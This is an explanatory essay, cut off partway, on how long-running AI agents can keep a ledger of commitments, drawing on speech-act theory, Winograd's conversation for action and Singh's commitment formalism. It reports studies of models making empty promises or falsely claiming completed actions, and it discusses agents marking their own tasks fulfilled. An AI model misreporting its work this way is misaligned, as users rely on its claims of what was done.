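# Tracking the status of promises and tasks in long-running AI agents

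## Why does an agent need a record of what it owes?

An AI agent that works for someone over weeks or months accumulates requests. It finishes some of them, while the person who asked cancels others, changes them partway through, or forgets about them. Before it acts, the agent has to determine which requests it is still obliged to carry out. One way to do this is to store a list of the requests with a status for each, so the agent doesn't have to work out their status again from old conversations.

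In the 1980s, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores built a theory of office work around requests and promises, and researchers on multi-agent systems (systems in which several independent programs deal with one another) later formalized commitments. Keeping track of commitments has become a practical problem again with agents built on language models, because of how they store and lose information about what has happened.

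### How an agent keeps its past

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads text, picks an action such as sending an email or querying a supplier's website, gets the result back as more text, and repeats the process.

In each round the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. The window has a fixed size, and as it fills, the model recalls any given part of it less accurately. Anthropic reports this decline, which engineers call context rot, in every model, though it is gentler in some. The window is also short-lived. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls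 it volatile working memory that vanishes at the end of the call.

A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, only what the agent or its software stored outside the context window remains. The technology news site VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Long jobs can also outgrow the window within a single session. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes its history and continues from the summary. Nobody can fully predict the harm from what a summary omits, because a detail that looks trivial at the time may matter three days later.

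Stored memory is anything outside the window that the agent can read back, such as a file of notes, a database or a complete log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that writes every event to an append-only log, which software can add to but not alter, and lets the agent reread any part of it. (Anthropic calls this log a "session", which is a different use of the word.) With such a log, compaction no longer destroys anything for good, but the agent still needs more than the log.

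### Ana's chairs and Ben's list

Suppose that Ana is organising an event with the help of an agent.

- On 2 March she asks it to order 40 chairs by 10 March, and to send the guest list to Ben once registration closes.
- On 4 March she changes 40 to 60.
- On 6 March Ben says the list is not needed.
- On 9 March a new session starts.

Suppose also that the log is complete. The new session has a day left to deal with the chairs and must find out what remains to be done. The log shows that Ana asked for 40 chairs on 2 March. That will always be true, but whether the agent should still act on her request depends on everything that has or hasn't happened since. If the earlier session never placed an order, there may be no entry recording that, and the new session would have to notice that an order is missing.

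Searching the log does not solve this problem. A search for "chairs" can return the message of 2 March as easily as the correction of 4 March. If Ben wrote something like "don't bother, I have what I need", a search for the guest list may miss his message.

Anybody can work out a bank balance from the list of transactions, because everybody agrees on how to add them up. There is no such agreement on how to work out what an agent owes from a log of requests. For example, it may be unclear whether Ana's message of 4 March adjusts her first request or replaces it, or whether Ben can cancel something that Ana asked for. Reading the log more closely will not settle questions like these, because the answers depend on what each person has the right to change.

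A good model could probably reread four messages and mostly get them right, so a separate record may add little for a history this short. After six months, though, every session would have to repeat the reconstruction over thousands of messages, and two sessions might reach different results. If a session opens with a question about catering, the model also has no particular reason to search the history for chairs. Anthropic promises only that its log will be durable and available to query. The model and the software around it have to work out what the entries mean taken together.

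A ledger, a stored list of commitments with their statuses, can also mislead an agent. Ding and colleagues name its characteristic failures as "false continuity and stale commitments". The agent treats a task as open after somebody has finished or cancelled it, or resumes one whose preconditions have since changed. An out-of-date ledger may well do more harm than having none, because it gives the agent an answer and so removes the reason to check.

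### Facts, tasks, intentions and commitments

Part of the difficulty is that, as Ding and colleagues point out, the different types of memory in an agent are often the same kind of text entry with different tags. Four of the things such an entry may describe are easy to confuse.

The capacity of Ana's hall is a fact. It may be wrong or out of date, but it doesn't by itself call for any action. Comparing the prices of chair suppliers is a task, a piece of work that somebody could do, whether or not anyone wants it done. If the agent plans to compare three suppliers this afternoon, it has an intention, which it may drop if a better plan turns up. (An intention here is a plan in a language model's context that steers its next steps, whether or not the model intends things in the full human sense.) Ana asked the agent to get the chairs and it agreed, so it also has a commitment, something it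 owes her. The agent may change how it gets the chairs, but a better plan doesn't free it from getting them.

In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, the computer scientist Singh distinguishes psychological commitment, which binds an agent to its own course of action, from social commitment, in which a debtor owes an action to a creditor. His example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. An agent can also pursue a goal that it has promised to nobody.

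Unlike a goal, which belongs to a single agent, a commitment in this sense is public, which makes it easier to record. Ana, her agent and an outside auditor can all establish what the agent owes from the messages, without knowing what goes on inside the model. The agent's plan is therefore poor evidence of what it owes. If compaction removes the line about chairs from the plan, the agent loses that intention but still owes Ana the chairs.

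Philosophers have long found promises peculiar. Most moral duties hold towards everyone, but a promise binds the promisor only to the promisee, and the act of promising itself seems to create the obligation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that the promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty in relation to some specific matter". A record of a commitment, unlike a note of a task, therefore needs to name the promisee. Singh distinguishes commitments from moral obligations, so one can speak of what an agent owes without assuming that software has moral duties.

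### Remembering what happened and remembering to act

Psychologists distinguish retrospective from prospective memory, a distinction that cuts across these four. Retrospective memory is memory of what has happened, while prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intention later, at the right time or on the right occasion, while busy with something else. Prospective memory draws on retrospective memory, and a lapse can occur in either part. *Why do we forget?* (Haas, Hering and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forgetting that or when one had to do something from forgetting what it was.

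Most memory systems for agents are retrospective, meaning that they look for past information relevant to the present situation. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates what this leaves out with a user who asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions may well lead the agent to recall the request, but it should wait. When an approval notice arrives, the agent should share the slides, even though nobody has repeated the request. If it recalls the request after that, it should not share them again. The agent may recall the request perfectly all three times, but the right behaviour is different each time.

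Their system, Pro-Memory, therefore keeps a separate set of pending intentions. An intention counts as pending because it is in the set, and a retrieved message does not count as an outstanding obligation merely because the agent has found it. ("Intention" in this literature covers plans and commitments alike.)

People usually leave plans undone for reasons other than forgetting. Haas and colleagues had 102 distance-learning students enter two plans for the next day each evening, over two five-day periods, and report the following evening whether they had carried them out and, if not, why. The students recorded 1,823 intentions, and forgetting accounted for only about 10 to 14% of those they didn't carry out. The other reasons they could give included changed priorities, lack of time, fatigue and outside events such as bad weather. These are self-reports, and people may prefer some excuses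 to others, but a second dataset gave largely the same results. Similarly, if 10 March passes without chairs, Ana can't tell whether the agent lost the request, put it off, or took some message as a cancellation.

### Two errors, each the cure for the other

An agent that misjudges the status of a commitment can act on one that is closed or abandon one that is open. Ben's message could lead to either error. The agent would be wrong to send the guest list if the message closed that request, and wrong to stay silent after registration closes if it didn't.

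People make the first error too, and psychologists call it a commission error. Taking a dose of medicine twice is one of the more dangerous examples. Mello, Matos and Albuquerque (2024), in *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, produced such errors in the laboratory. Students sorted words from non-words on a screen and were told to press Q whenever certain syllables appeared. The syllables did not appear, and the experimenters then cancelled the instruction. Ten minutes later, the students repeated the sorting task, this time with the syllables in it. Of the 24 students who saw them on a coloured background, 13 pressed Q at least once; of the 26 who saw them on the ordinary black one, 6 did. The groups were small. The researchers excluded students who could not recall the instruction or its cancellation at the end, so those who pressed Q had not simply lost the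 information that it was cancelled. An experiment on people cannot show whether language models fail by a similar mechanism.

An agent can easily avoid acting on closed commitments by never doing anything, or avoid abandoning open ones by carrying out every request it can find at every opportunity. A test that counts only one of these errors will therefore give a perfect score to a useless agent.

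*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether an agent acts on deferred tasks when, and only when, they are due. The benchmark simulates a week in 80 steps. At each step, the agent continues an everyday activity and decides whether any deferred task is due, choosing from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. The score combines three counts: due actions the agent took (true positives, TP), actions it took that were not due (false positives, FP), and due actions it missed (false negatives, FN).

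F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose an agent has 100 chances to act in a week, and action is due on five of them. An agent that never acts has no false positives but five misses, and scores 0. An agent that always acts misses nothing but takes 95 wrong actions, and scores 10/105, or about 0.10. An agent that takes four of the five due actions and one wrong action scores 8/10.

Real agents show a milder form of the same trade-off. Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in several set-ups. With no special help, the models took 199 wrong actions in total and completed 37.5% of the tasks that changed along the way. With an automatic reminder every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for news, they completed 47.2% of those tasks, the highest share in any set-up, but took 489 wrong actions. Asking the models to keep a running to-do list reduced wrong actions from 199 to 134 and raised the overall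 score slightly, from 60.0% to 62.8%. However, success on tasks announced on one day and due on another fell from 44.6% to 37.5%, a difference of only four tasks because each model had just seven of them.

False positives on this benchmark include acting too early and acting on a decoy, as well as acting on a closed commitment. Only two of the week's events were outright cancellations. Newer models have appeared since the eight were tested, so current levels are probably different.

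The content of the extra memory seems to matter more than the amount. Bei and colleagues ran the same benchmark with Claude Haiku, a small model. Adding MemoryOS, a general-purpose memory system, raised the share of due tasks that the agent carried out from 48% to 60%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 58% to 84%. Both rates also rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. With Pro-Memory instead, Haiku carried out 64% of due tasks with a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. Pro-Memory changes several things at once, including a review of each action before the agent takes it, so the gains can't all be attributed to its separate list of pending intentions. Still, the result suggests that an agent can reduce missed tasks and false alarms together.

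## How does speech-act theory decide when a request is open or closed?

A list of pending commitments needs rules for adding and removing items. Winograd and Flores took theirs from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats talking as a way of doing things. On their account, a request opens and closes through what the two parties say to each other. Doing the work, such as ordering chairs, does not by itself change the request's status.

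### Utterances that are actions

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people use some utterances to perform actions rather than to make true or false statements. An official who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" marries the couple by saying it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* describes two ways such acts can go wrong. In a misfire, the speaker fails to perform the act. For example, a person can't name a ship without the authority to do so, or make a bet that nobody takes. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act, but badly. A person who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise.

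A speaker can also take some acts back. If someone makes a promise on Monday and the promisee lets them retract it on Wednesday, they still made the promise, but it no longer binds them. An agent reading Ana's log therefore has to look for later acts that cancel earlier ones.

John Searle, Austin's student, sorted speech acts by what a speaker does in making them. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, lists Searle's five kinds:

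- An assertive commits the speaker to the truth of something ("The chairs have arrived").
- A directive tries to get the hearer to do something ("Please order 40 chairs"). Questions belong here too, because they ask for an answer.
- A commissive commits the speaker to a future course of action ("I'll order them today").
- A declaration makes something so ("I hereby appoint you treasurer").
- An expressive conveys a psychological state, as an apology does.

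Winograd calls directives "requests" and commissives "promises" for short. Both concern a future action, to be done by the hearer if it's a request and by the speaker if it's a promise. A request alone doesn't bind the hearer, so Ana's agent doesn't owe her any chairs until it accepts. A promise also has to concern something the speaker could do, so it doesn't count as a promise if both sides plainly see that the speaker couldn't do it.

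Promises and reports relate to the world in opposite ways, which the encyclopedia illustrates with an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman sends her husband out with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout, the two lists are identical. But if either list didn't match the cart, the husband should change the cart, while the detective should change his list. An agent's memory holds both kinds of entry. "60 chairs, delivery 10 March" could be an instruction or the record of an order. If no such order exists, the agent should place one in the first case and correct its notes in the second.

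The wording often doesn't determine which kind of act a speaker has performed. In Winograd's example, "It's time for lunch" may be a statement or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom. Even "I guess" can be a promise. Ben's "don't bother, I have what I need" could be a release from the request or a polite remark.

### The conversation for action

Winograd and Flores linked these acts into a structure they called the conversation for action, in which one party, A, makes a request of another, B. In the example, Ana is A and her agent is B. Winograd's diagram has nine numbered states, joined by lines that each stand for a speech act by A or B.

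Ana's request for chairs moves the conversation from state 1 to state 2. The agent can now promise to get them (state 3), decline (state 8) or make a counter-offer (state 6), such as 30 chairs by the same date. Ana can cancel while she waits. If she gets a counter-offer, she can accept it (state 3), cancel, or make her own, which returns the conversation to state 2.

Once the agent has promised, it usually reports next that it has met the conditions of satisfaction (state 4). Ana then either declares herself satisfied (state 5) or rejects the report, which returns the conversation to state 3. After the promise, the agent can also back out (state 7) and Ana can withdraw (state 9). Winograd adds that in any state either party may back out or propose a change to the conditions.

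Smith and Cohen (1996) trace the paths through the diagram in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* and name states 5, 7, 8 and 9 as final. The table adds the status each state would have in an agent's ledger.

| State | Where things stand | Main next moves | Ledger status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has asked for anything | A requests | No entry |
| 2 | A has made a request | B promises, counter-offers or declines; A cancels | Awaiting B's answer |
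| 6 | B has made a counter-offer | A accepts, counters or cancels | Awaiting A's answer |
| 3 | B has promised | B reports completion or backs out; A withdraws | Open |
| 4 | B has reported completion | A accepts or rejects the report | Reported complete |
| 5 | A has declared satisfaction | None | Fulfilled |
| 7 | B has backed out of the promise | None | Cancelled |
| 8 | The conversation ended before any promise | None | Closed, never a commitment |
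| 9 | A has withdrawn after the promise | None | Cancelled |

Winograd counts a conversation as open unless it is in a final state. States 2 and 6 are therefore open: someone owes a reply, but no one has yet committed to supplying chairs. Smith and Cohen make this lack of commitment explicit for counter-offers, which they define as refusing the original request and stating that the speaker would accept a slightly different one. An agent that has offered 30 chairs and received no reply should therefore not order either 30 or 40.

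The diagram has no separate state for a commitment that a later one replaces. When Ana changes 40 chairs to 60, she is proposing new conditions of satisfaction, and on a strict reading the agent owes her 40 until it agrees to 60. Smith and Cohen also concluded from their own theory that some of the diagram's lines are wrong and others are missing. The diagram is probably best used as a good first list of the moves a record has to distinguish.

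### What the diagram implies for a record

A request can be closed without being satisfied. In all four final states, neither party is waiting for the other, but Ana has what she asked for only in state 5. A ledger with a single box for "closed" would record the chairs she received the same way as the chairs the agent gave up on.

The agent's report of completion is an assertive, so it can be false. In the diagram, Ana moves the conversation from state 4 to state 5. If the agent marks its own task as fulfilled when it reports the work done, it takes that step in her place.

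People often make these moves without saying anything. If Ana can see the chairs in the hall, the agent may not need to report them. If she leaves a report unanswered for long enough, both sides may treat her as satisfied. Winograd gives examples from a Norwegian hospital ward that the researcher Jens Kaasbøll had studied. Staff there treated a request as accepted unless somebody explicitly refused it, and doctors accepted the nurses' reports by reviewing the records on their next visit.

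Such conventions work because everyone on the ward knows them. Ana and her agent have none at first, so her silence after "I've ordered the chairs" may mean that she is content or that she hasn't opened the message. A ledger could leave the item at "reported complete" until a set date and then count silence as acceptance, but that would be fair only if Ana knew about the date.

The two parties can also understand the conditions of satisfaction differently. Ana asked the agent to order the chairs by 10 March. The agent may think it only has to place the order by then, while Ana expects the chairs to be in the hall. On the ward, whether a generic drug satisfied a request for a brand-name one depended on standard practice and local rules. People clear up such differences by asking, as when a nurse replies to an instruction with "Right now, or with the morning meds?" But no request is completely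 precise, and an agent that asked about every possible gap would be exhausting to work with.

Written records also depend on shared background. Kaasbøll noticed that some of a patient's medicines were missing from the ward's medicine cards. A nurse explained that everybody knew the patient was going to have them, and that somebody had erased the entry only because the patient had spent some days in intensive care. An outsider reading the cards would have concluded that the treatment was over. An agent starting a new session also lacks the shared background, so the reason for a status change may matter as much as the status.

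### The four-phase loop

In 1992 the software company Action Technologies published a simpler version of the scheme. Medina-Mora, Winograd and colleagues (1992), in *The Action Workflow Approach to Workflow Management Technology*, describe a loop between a customer, who wants something done, and a performer, who does it. It has four phases:

1. Proposal: the customer requests an action, or the performer offers one, with stated conditions of satisfaction.
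2. Agreement: the two settle the conditions, including the dates.
3. Performance: the performer does the work and declares it complete.
4. Satisfaction: the customer declares that the result is satisfactory.

The loop has no separate phase for refusals or withdrawals, and the paper refers readers to the older diagram for them. The loop's main advantage is that it can contain other loops. In the paper's example, a personnel director asks a manager to review a job candidate. The manager first schedules the interviews, which counts as part of the agreement phase because the manager can't promise a completion date until the interviews have dates. In the performance phase, a smaller loop starts for each interviewer, who owes the manager an evaluation form. If a form is a day late, the software sends a reminder. When all the forms are in, the software declares the review complete and asks the director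 whether the result is satisfactory.

In that last step, software could work out completion from the smaller loops, but the designers left a person to decide whether the request was satisfied. Ana's request for chairs has the same structure. Her agent is the performer in its loop with her and the customer in a second loop with the chair supplier. If the supplier writes that the chairs have shipped, that message is a report in the second loop, and the agent's commitment to Ana stays open.

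### The Coordinator

Action Technologies had already built the conversation for action into The Coordinator, an office messaging program that Winograd describes in detail. To ask for something, a user chose "Request" from a menu, wrote the message in ordinary language, and could add dates by which the recipient should respond and finish. When the recipient chose "Answer", the program offered only the moves that made sense in the current state, such as "Promise", "Counter-offer" and "Decline". After promising, the recipient no longer saw "Decline" but could choose "Cancel" or "Cancel/New-promise". The latter is close to superseding a commitment in a ledger.

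Because the program tracked the state of every conversation, users could search by status. Winograd describes the menu as an answer to the question "What do I have to do now?" It included "Missing my response", "Missing other's response", "My promises/offers", "My requests" and a list of the commitments due on a given date. The program hid closed conversations by default.

The first and third of these lists can differ. If Ben offers to help Ana with the seating plan, it is her turn to respond, so the conversation appears under "Missing my response" even though she has promised him nothing. An agent that keeps one general to-do list can't distinguish the replies it owes from the work it has promised.

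The program's patent, *Method and apparatus for structuring and managing human communications*, describes how the program could identify what had not yet happened. Each conversation record listed the participants, their roles, the moves so far and the "incompletions", meaning the moves still missing. Ana's log has no entry for the missing report on the chairs, but such a record would include one from the moment the agent promised the chairs.

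### Who decides what kind of act it was

Users of the Coordinator declared when they were making a request or a promise, and the program relied on those declarations, so it never had to interpret a message. Winograd considered this a key design choice because it let people write in whatever way their readers would understand. A request could consist of the single word "Noon?" if the sender and recipient often had lunch together.

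Designers of software agents at first took the same approach. The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the formal languages KQML and FIPA-ACL, which require all the agents to share a set of terms and a strict protocol. But Smith and Cohen complained that KQML had no precise semantics, so two designers could not be sure they meant the same thing by the same label. Agents built on language models can communicate in plain language instead. This is far more flexible, but somebody now has to work out which acts the words perform.

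A model usually makes this decision. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, a second model reads the conversation at each turn and decides which requests are new, ongoing, abandoned by the customer or duplicates of each other. Ordinary code stores the resulting state reliably, but if the model mistakes a passing remark for a cancellation, the code will record the request as cancelled.

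Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how hard it is to detect promises. In *Empty Commitments*, they built a detector for promises of later action and compared it with DailyDialog, a collection of conversations with labels for each speech act. On 300 utterances, the detector found only 20% of those that DailyDialog labels as commissives. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.10, where 1 is perfect.

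The researchers had expected the low figure, because DailyDialog's label also covers accepting or declining an offer and actions within the conversation. It therefore reflects the difference between two definitions of "commissive" more than the detector's skill. With the researchers' own definition, the full checker agreed reasonably well with human annotators on how to classify an agent's response (0.70 on the same scale). A ledger's designers must therefore decide what counts as a promise before they can measure how well an agent recognises one.

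### Suchman's objection and Winograd's reply

In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected that systems like The Coordinator impose "discipline and control" on their users. A journal version followed in 1994, with a reply from Winograd.

In speech-act theory, as she reads it, speakers have intentions and use language to convey them. But studies of recorded conversations show that hearers' responses help shape what a speaker turns out to mean, even partway through a sentence. The Coordinator avoided this difficulty by making speakers label each message. In her view, a simple label doesn't make the act simple, just as a scheme of primary colours wouldn't make painting simple.

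Her other argument is that people who classify others gain some control over them, and that people resist by inventing categories of their own. Her example, from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, is teenage drivers who called themselves "hotrodders", a category whose rules they could enforce themselves. The Coordinator's categories, by contrast, came from its designers, and its records let members of an organization hold one another accountable, much as a bookkeeper's ledger does. She also cites field reports that users used some parts of the program and ignored others.

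In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) accepted the comparison with a ledger and argued that it supported his position. His grandfather ran a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying suppliers out of it, which worked until the business grew. A large organization needs standard accounts so that people who never meet can follow what is happening, and Winograd thought it needed standard records of promises for the same reason. He also denied that the theory was meant to capture everything people do when they talk.

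He conceded, however, that explicit categories had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than for researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that the people whose work a system represents should help design it, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures everything that matters. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, replied that she had been asking who gets to define the categories and who has to live under them, not whether categories are useful. She thought The Coordinator presented managers' concerns as if they were everyone's.

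Much of the argument about power is unconvincing when applied to software, because making an agent account for its promises doesn't wrong it, at least on the grounds Suchman gives. Winograd's analogy also fits agents fairly well. Sessions that share no memory are like employees who never meet, so even an agent with one user has the large firm's problem.

But the agent is also classifying Ana's side of the conversation. The Coordinator's users chose their own labels, whereas the agent may label Ana's casual remark a cancellation, or her silence an acceptance, without telling her. If her employer can read the ledger, it could later cite that entry as evidence that she approved the work. For Ana, the objection is if anything stronger than it was in 1993. Letting her see and correct the labels would answer part of it, but Suchman's argument about meaning still applies in full because it never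 depended on who kept the record.

### Is an agent's "I will do it" a promise?

The scheme treats the agent's acceptance as a promise. Several philosophers doubt that a language model can make one, or perform any speech act.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. He says that speech acts require an understanding of other minds, which in turn requires a grasp of causes. The argument depends heavily on the premise that models cannot understand causal relations, which can be tested as models change.

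Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that asserting something is part of a social practice with norms, so a speaker must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with. Users can mark a chatbot down for being wrong, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that this is in no sense bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests. Their argument is about assertion, but it seems to apply at least as well to promises. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against the view that chatbots can assert things.

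A model's lack of real intentions would not by itself show that it cannot make promises. In Austin's example, a guest who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still promised. Liberman (2020) similarly proposes that publicly expressing a state of mind brings the commitments that normally go with it, whether or not the speaker is in that state. The harder problem is whether there is anyone who can be held to a model's promise.

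Some philosophers hold that a chatbot speaks on behalf of the people or company that made or own it, and that they are the ones who promise. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this proxy view for simple cases. For example, if you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology.

Löhr then imagines a later Alexa that learns from its owner. You ask it to turn on the oven at 6 pm, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. Amazon warned you that the product would make mistakes while it learned, the product is not defective, and Amazon's engineers could neither control nor predict this failure. So the company is not answerable to you for the broken promise, and the chatbot doesn't seem capable of being answerable. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He concludes that we must either accept that chatbots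 don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or extend the idea of responsibility to some of them, which he prefers.

The argument depends on cases in which no human had control or could have foreseen the failure, and many of the promises that agents break don't fit that description. Tang and colleagues study "empty commitments", such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't run again until the user writes. Whether such a promise is empty depends on the agent's tools and set-up when it makes the promise, and the company that deploys the agent can check these in advance.

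Tang and colleagues tested four smaller open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 293 requests of this kind. When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9% of their responses promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4%, although it also graded the responses. Giving the smaller models a short paragraph on what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures on requests where no tool could have helped.

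Löhr's gap requires control and foresight to be absent, but a company that leaves that paragraph out has both. His argument is more convincing when the agent had the right tool, said it would use it, and then didn't, for no reason that anyone can find. All five models in the study sometimes failed this way too.

### Whether the record depends on the answer

Suppose the agent told Ana it would get 60 chairs by 10 March. If Löhr is right, the agent may owe her the chairs. On the proxy view, the company behind the agent owes them. If the agent's words were not a promise, Ana's request still counts as one because a person made it, and the agent's reply may have led her to stop looking for chairs elsewhere. On each view, the entry has the same conditions, date and status, and the agent should do the same thing about it in the next session.

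Winograd's diagram is useful here because it records only which moves the parties have made and recognised. As he says, it does not model anyone's mental state. Smith and Cohen define the same moves by the beliefs and goals of those who make them, so anyone who used their definitions literally in a ledger would have to take a side in the philosophical dispute.

The answer affects who appears as the debtor, and so whom Ana can complain to. It may also affect how freely the agent should be able to back out. Concern about losing people's trust helps keep a human colleague from breaking promises. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, nothing comparable restrains a model, so the software around it may have to set stricter limits on backing out (the move to state 7).

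The dispute matters more when an agent writes to someone else. Cousens asks in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* whether a person who receives a promise by email has really been promised anything, since a language model may have written the email. Suppose Ana's agent tells a caterer that she will confirm the numbers by Friday. Tang and colleagues don't count text that an agent drafts for its user as the agent's own commitment, so if Ana approved the message, the ledger should list her as the debtor. If she never saw it, perhaps nobody made the promise the caterer is relying on. The ledger can record who wrote the message and whether Ana approved it, but someone still has to decide whether she is bound by it.

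## What does the formal theory of commitments add?

Ana's second request was for her agent to send Ben the guest list once registration closes. Until that condition is met, the agent has made a promise but has nothing to do about it. Winograd's diagram puts this promise in state 3, along with promises that are already due, and has no state for a promise whose deadline has passed. Singh and other researchers on multi-agent systems developed a theory in which the condition is part of the promise. The theory's rules for what opens and closes a promise are exact enough for software to apply.

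### A promise with its condition written in

Singh writes a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

This means the debtor commits to the creditor that if the antecedent comes true, the consequent will too. The promise about the guest list is C(agent, Ana, registration has closed, Ben has the list). Ana is the creditor because the agent made the promise to her. Ben only benefits from it, and Singh deliberately leaves beneficiaries out of the general definition. If a promise has no condition, its antecedent is "true".

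The lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) list seven operations on commitments. Suppose a supplier offers to deliver 60 chairs if Ana pays $300. The agent is buying on Ana's behalf, so she is the creditor.

| Operation | Who or what brings it about | In the example | What the supplier then owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The supplier sends the offer | Chairs, if Ana pays |
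| Detach | The antecedent comes true | Ana pays | Chairs, with no further condition |
| Discharge | The consequent comes true | The chairs arrive | Nothing |
| Cancel | The debtor | The supplier withdraws | Nothing under this commitment |
| Release | The creditor | Ana says she no longer needs the chairs | Nothing |
| Delegate | The debtor | The supplier passes the order to another firm | Depends on the version of the theory |
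| Assign | The creditor | Ana hands the booking over to Ben | Chairs, but to Ben |

In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh specify that only the debtor can create a commitment. A request alone therefore creates none, as in the conversation for action. They add that a debtor who cancels a commitment usually takes on another to make up for it.

The effect of delegation is less settled. For Yolum and Singh, delegation ends the old commitment, so the supplier is no longer responsible once the other firm takes over. In Singh's later slides, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. The later rule is safer for an agent that hands part of its work to a second agent, because the first agent still owes Ana the result if the second one fails.

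### Commitment machines

Yolum and Singh wanted software that didn't have to follow a fixed sequence of messages. Their example is NetBill, a system for selling electronic goods. The customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then sends the goods in encrypted form, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt with the key. A program that follows only this sequence can't handle a merchant who sends the goods first as a free trial, or a customer who accepts without asking the price.

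A commitment machine describes each state by the facts that hold and the commitments in force, and each action by its effect on them. Software can derive the transitions between states by logic, so nobody has to draw them by hand. If the goods have arrived and the customer has paid, in either order, the merchant owes a receipt, so that state can't be final. In Yolum and Singh's version of NetBill, the parties may stop after an unanswered request, after an unaccepted offer, or when goods, payment and receipt have all been delivered.

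Yolum and Singh also showed how to convert a commitment machine into an ordinary state diagram, so that an agent doesn't have to do any logical reasoning while it runs. They proved that the converted diagram never permits a sequence that the original rules forbid.

One of their rules covers the case where the consequent comes true before the antecedent. If the supplier delivers the chairs before Ana pays, its commitment ends and no new one replaces it. The offer bound only the supplier. Ana may well owe $300, but only if she promised to pay, for instance by accepting the offer. An agent that recorded every quote as a two-way deal could pay for things Ana never agreed to buy.

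### Working out the status from a log

*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) provides fixed rules for working out the status of a commitment from a log of events. It is a language for defining commitments in terms of database events, such as quotes and payments. The database stores only the events, and software queries them to work out the status whenever somebody asks, so there is no status field to forget to update.

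In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) use Cupid to define a simple purchase. A merchant's quote creates a commitment to ship goods. Payment by the customer within 10 time points of the quote detaches the commitment, and shipment within 5 time points of the payment discharges it. If each time point is a day, the queries are as follows.

| Status | What the query looks for |
|---|---|
| Created | A quote |
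| Detached | A quote, and a payment less than 10 days after it |
| Discharged | A quote, and a shipment less than 5 days after the payment |
| Expired | A quote, but no payment less than 10 days after it |
| Violated | A quote and a payment in time, but no shipment less than 5 days after the payment |

Suppose the merchant sends the quote on day 0. Here are three ways things could go:

- **The customer pays on day 4 and the merchant ships on day 7.** The payment beats its deadline of day 10 and sets a deadline of day 9 for the shipment. The commitment is detached on day 4 and discharged on day 7.
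- **The customer doesn't pay.** The commitment expires on day 10. Cupid's deadlines are strict, so a payment on day 10 itself would be too late.
- **The customer pays on day 4 and the merchant ships on day 11.** The commitment is detached on day 4 and violated on day 9. The late shipment goes into the log, but it doesn't undo the violation.

In the last case, nothing happens on day 9, so the log is the same as on day 8, but the answer to the query changes. If somebody had typed "open" into a ledger on day 4, the entry would still be "open" on day 10. According to Singh's slides, the same queries can also be run for a time other than the present, which helps determine who was responsible for what at that time.

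### Expired and violated

A commitment expires when its condition isn't met in time. If a merchant offers to ship goods for payment and no payment comes by the deadline, the offer lapses, and the merchant, who is the debtor, has not failed. A commitment is violated when the condition is met but the debtor doesn't deliver. If a ledger marked both as "overdue", an agent couldn't tell whether to ask for a new quote or complain about the old order.

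A violation can also create further commitments. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a merchant who fails to ship must refund 110% of the payment within nine days. Cupid can express this because the violation of one commitment can be the antecedent of another.

Some promises can never be violated, because they have no deadline. Chopra and Singh prove that a detached commitment will eventually be either discharged or violated if its deadlines are finite and count from its own creation or detachment. Ana's request about the guest list doesn't meet these conditions. She said when the agent becomes obliged to send the list, but not how soon afterwards it must arrive. The agent could put the job off forever, and no query would return a violation. Adding "within a day of registration closing" would solve the problem.

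### What the queries depend on

Cupid can only match events that refer to one another. If a payment record doesn't identify the order it pays for, the query finds no payment for that order, and the commitment never becomes detached. The queries also treat an event missing from the log as one that didn't happen. If the merchant shipped on time but nobody recorded it, the result is "violated".

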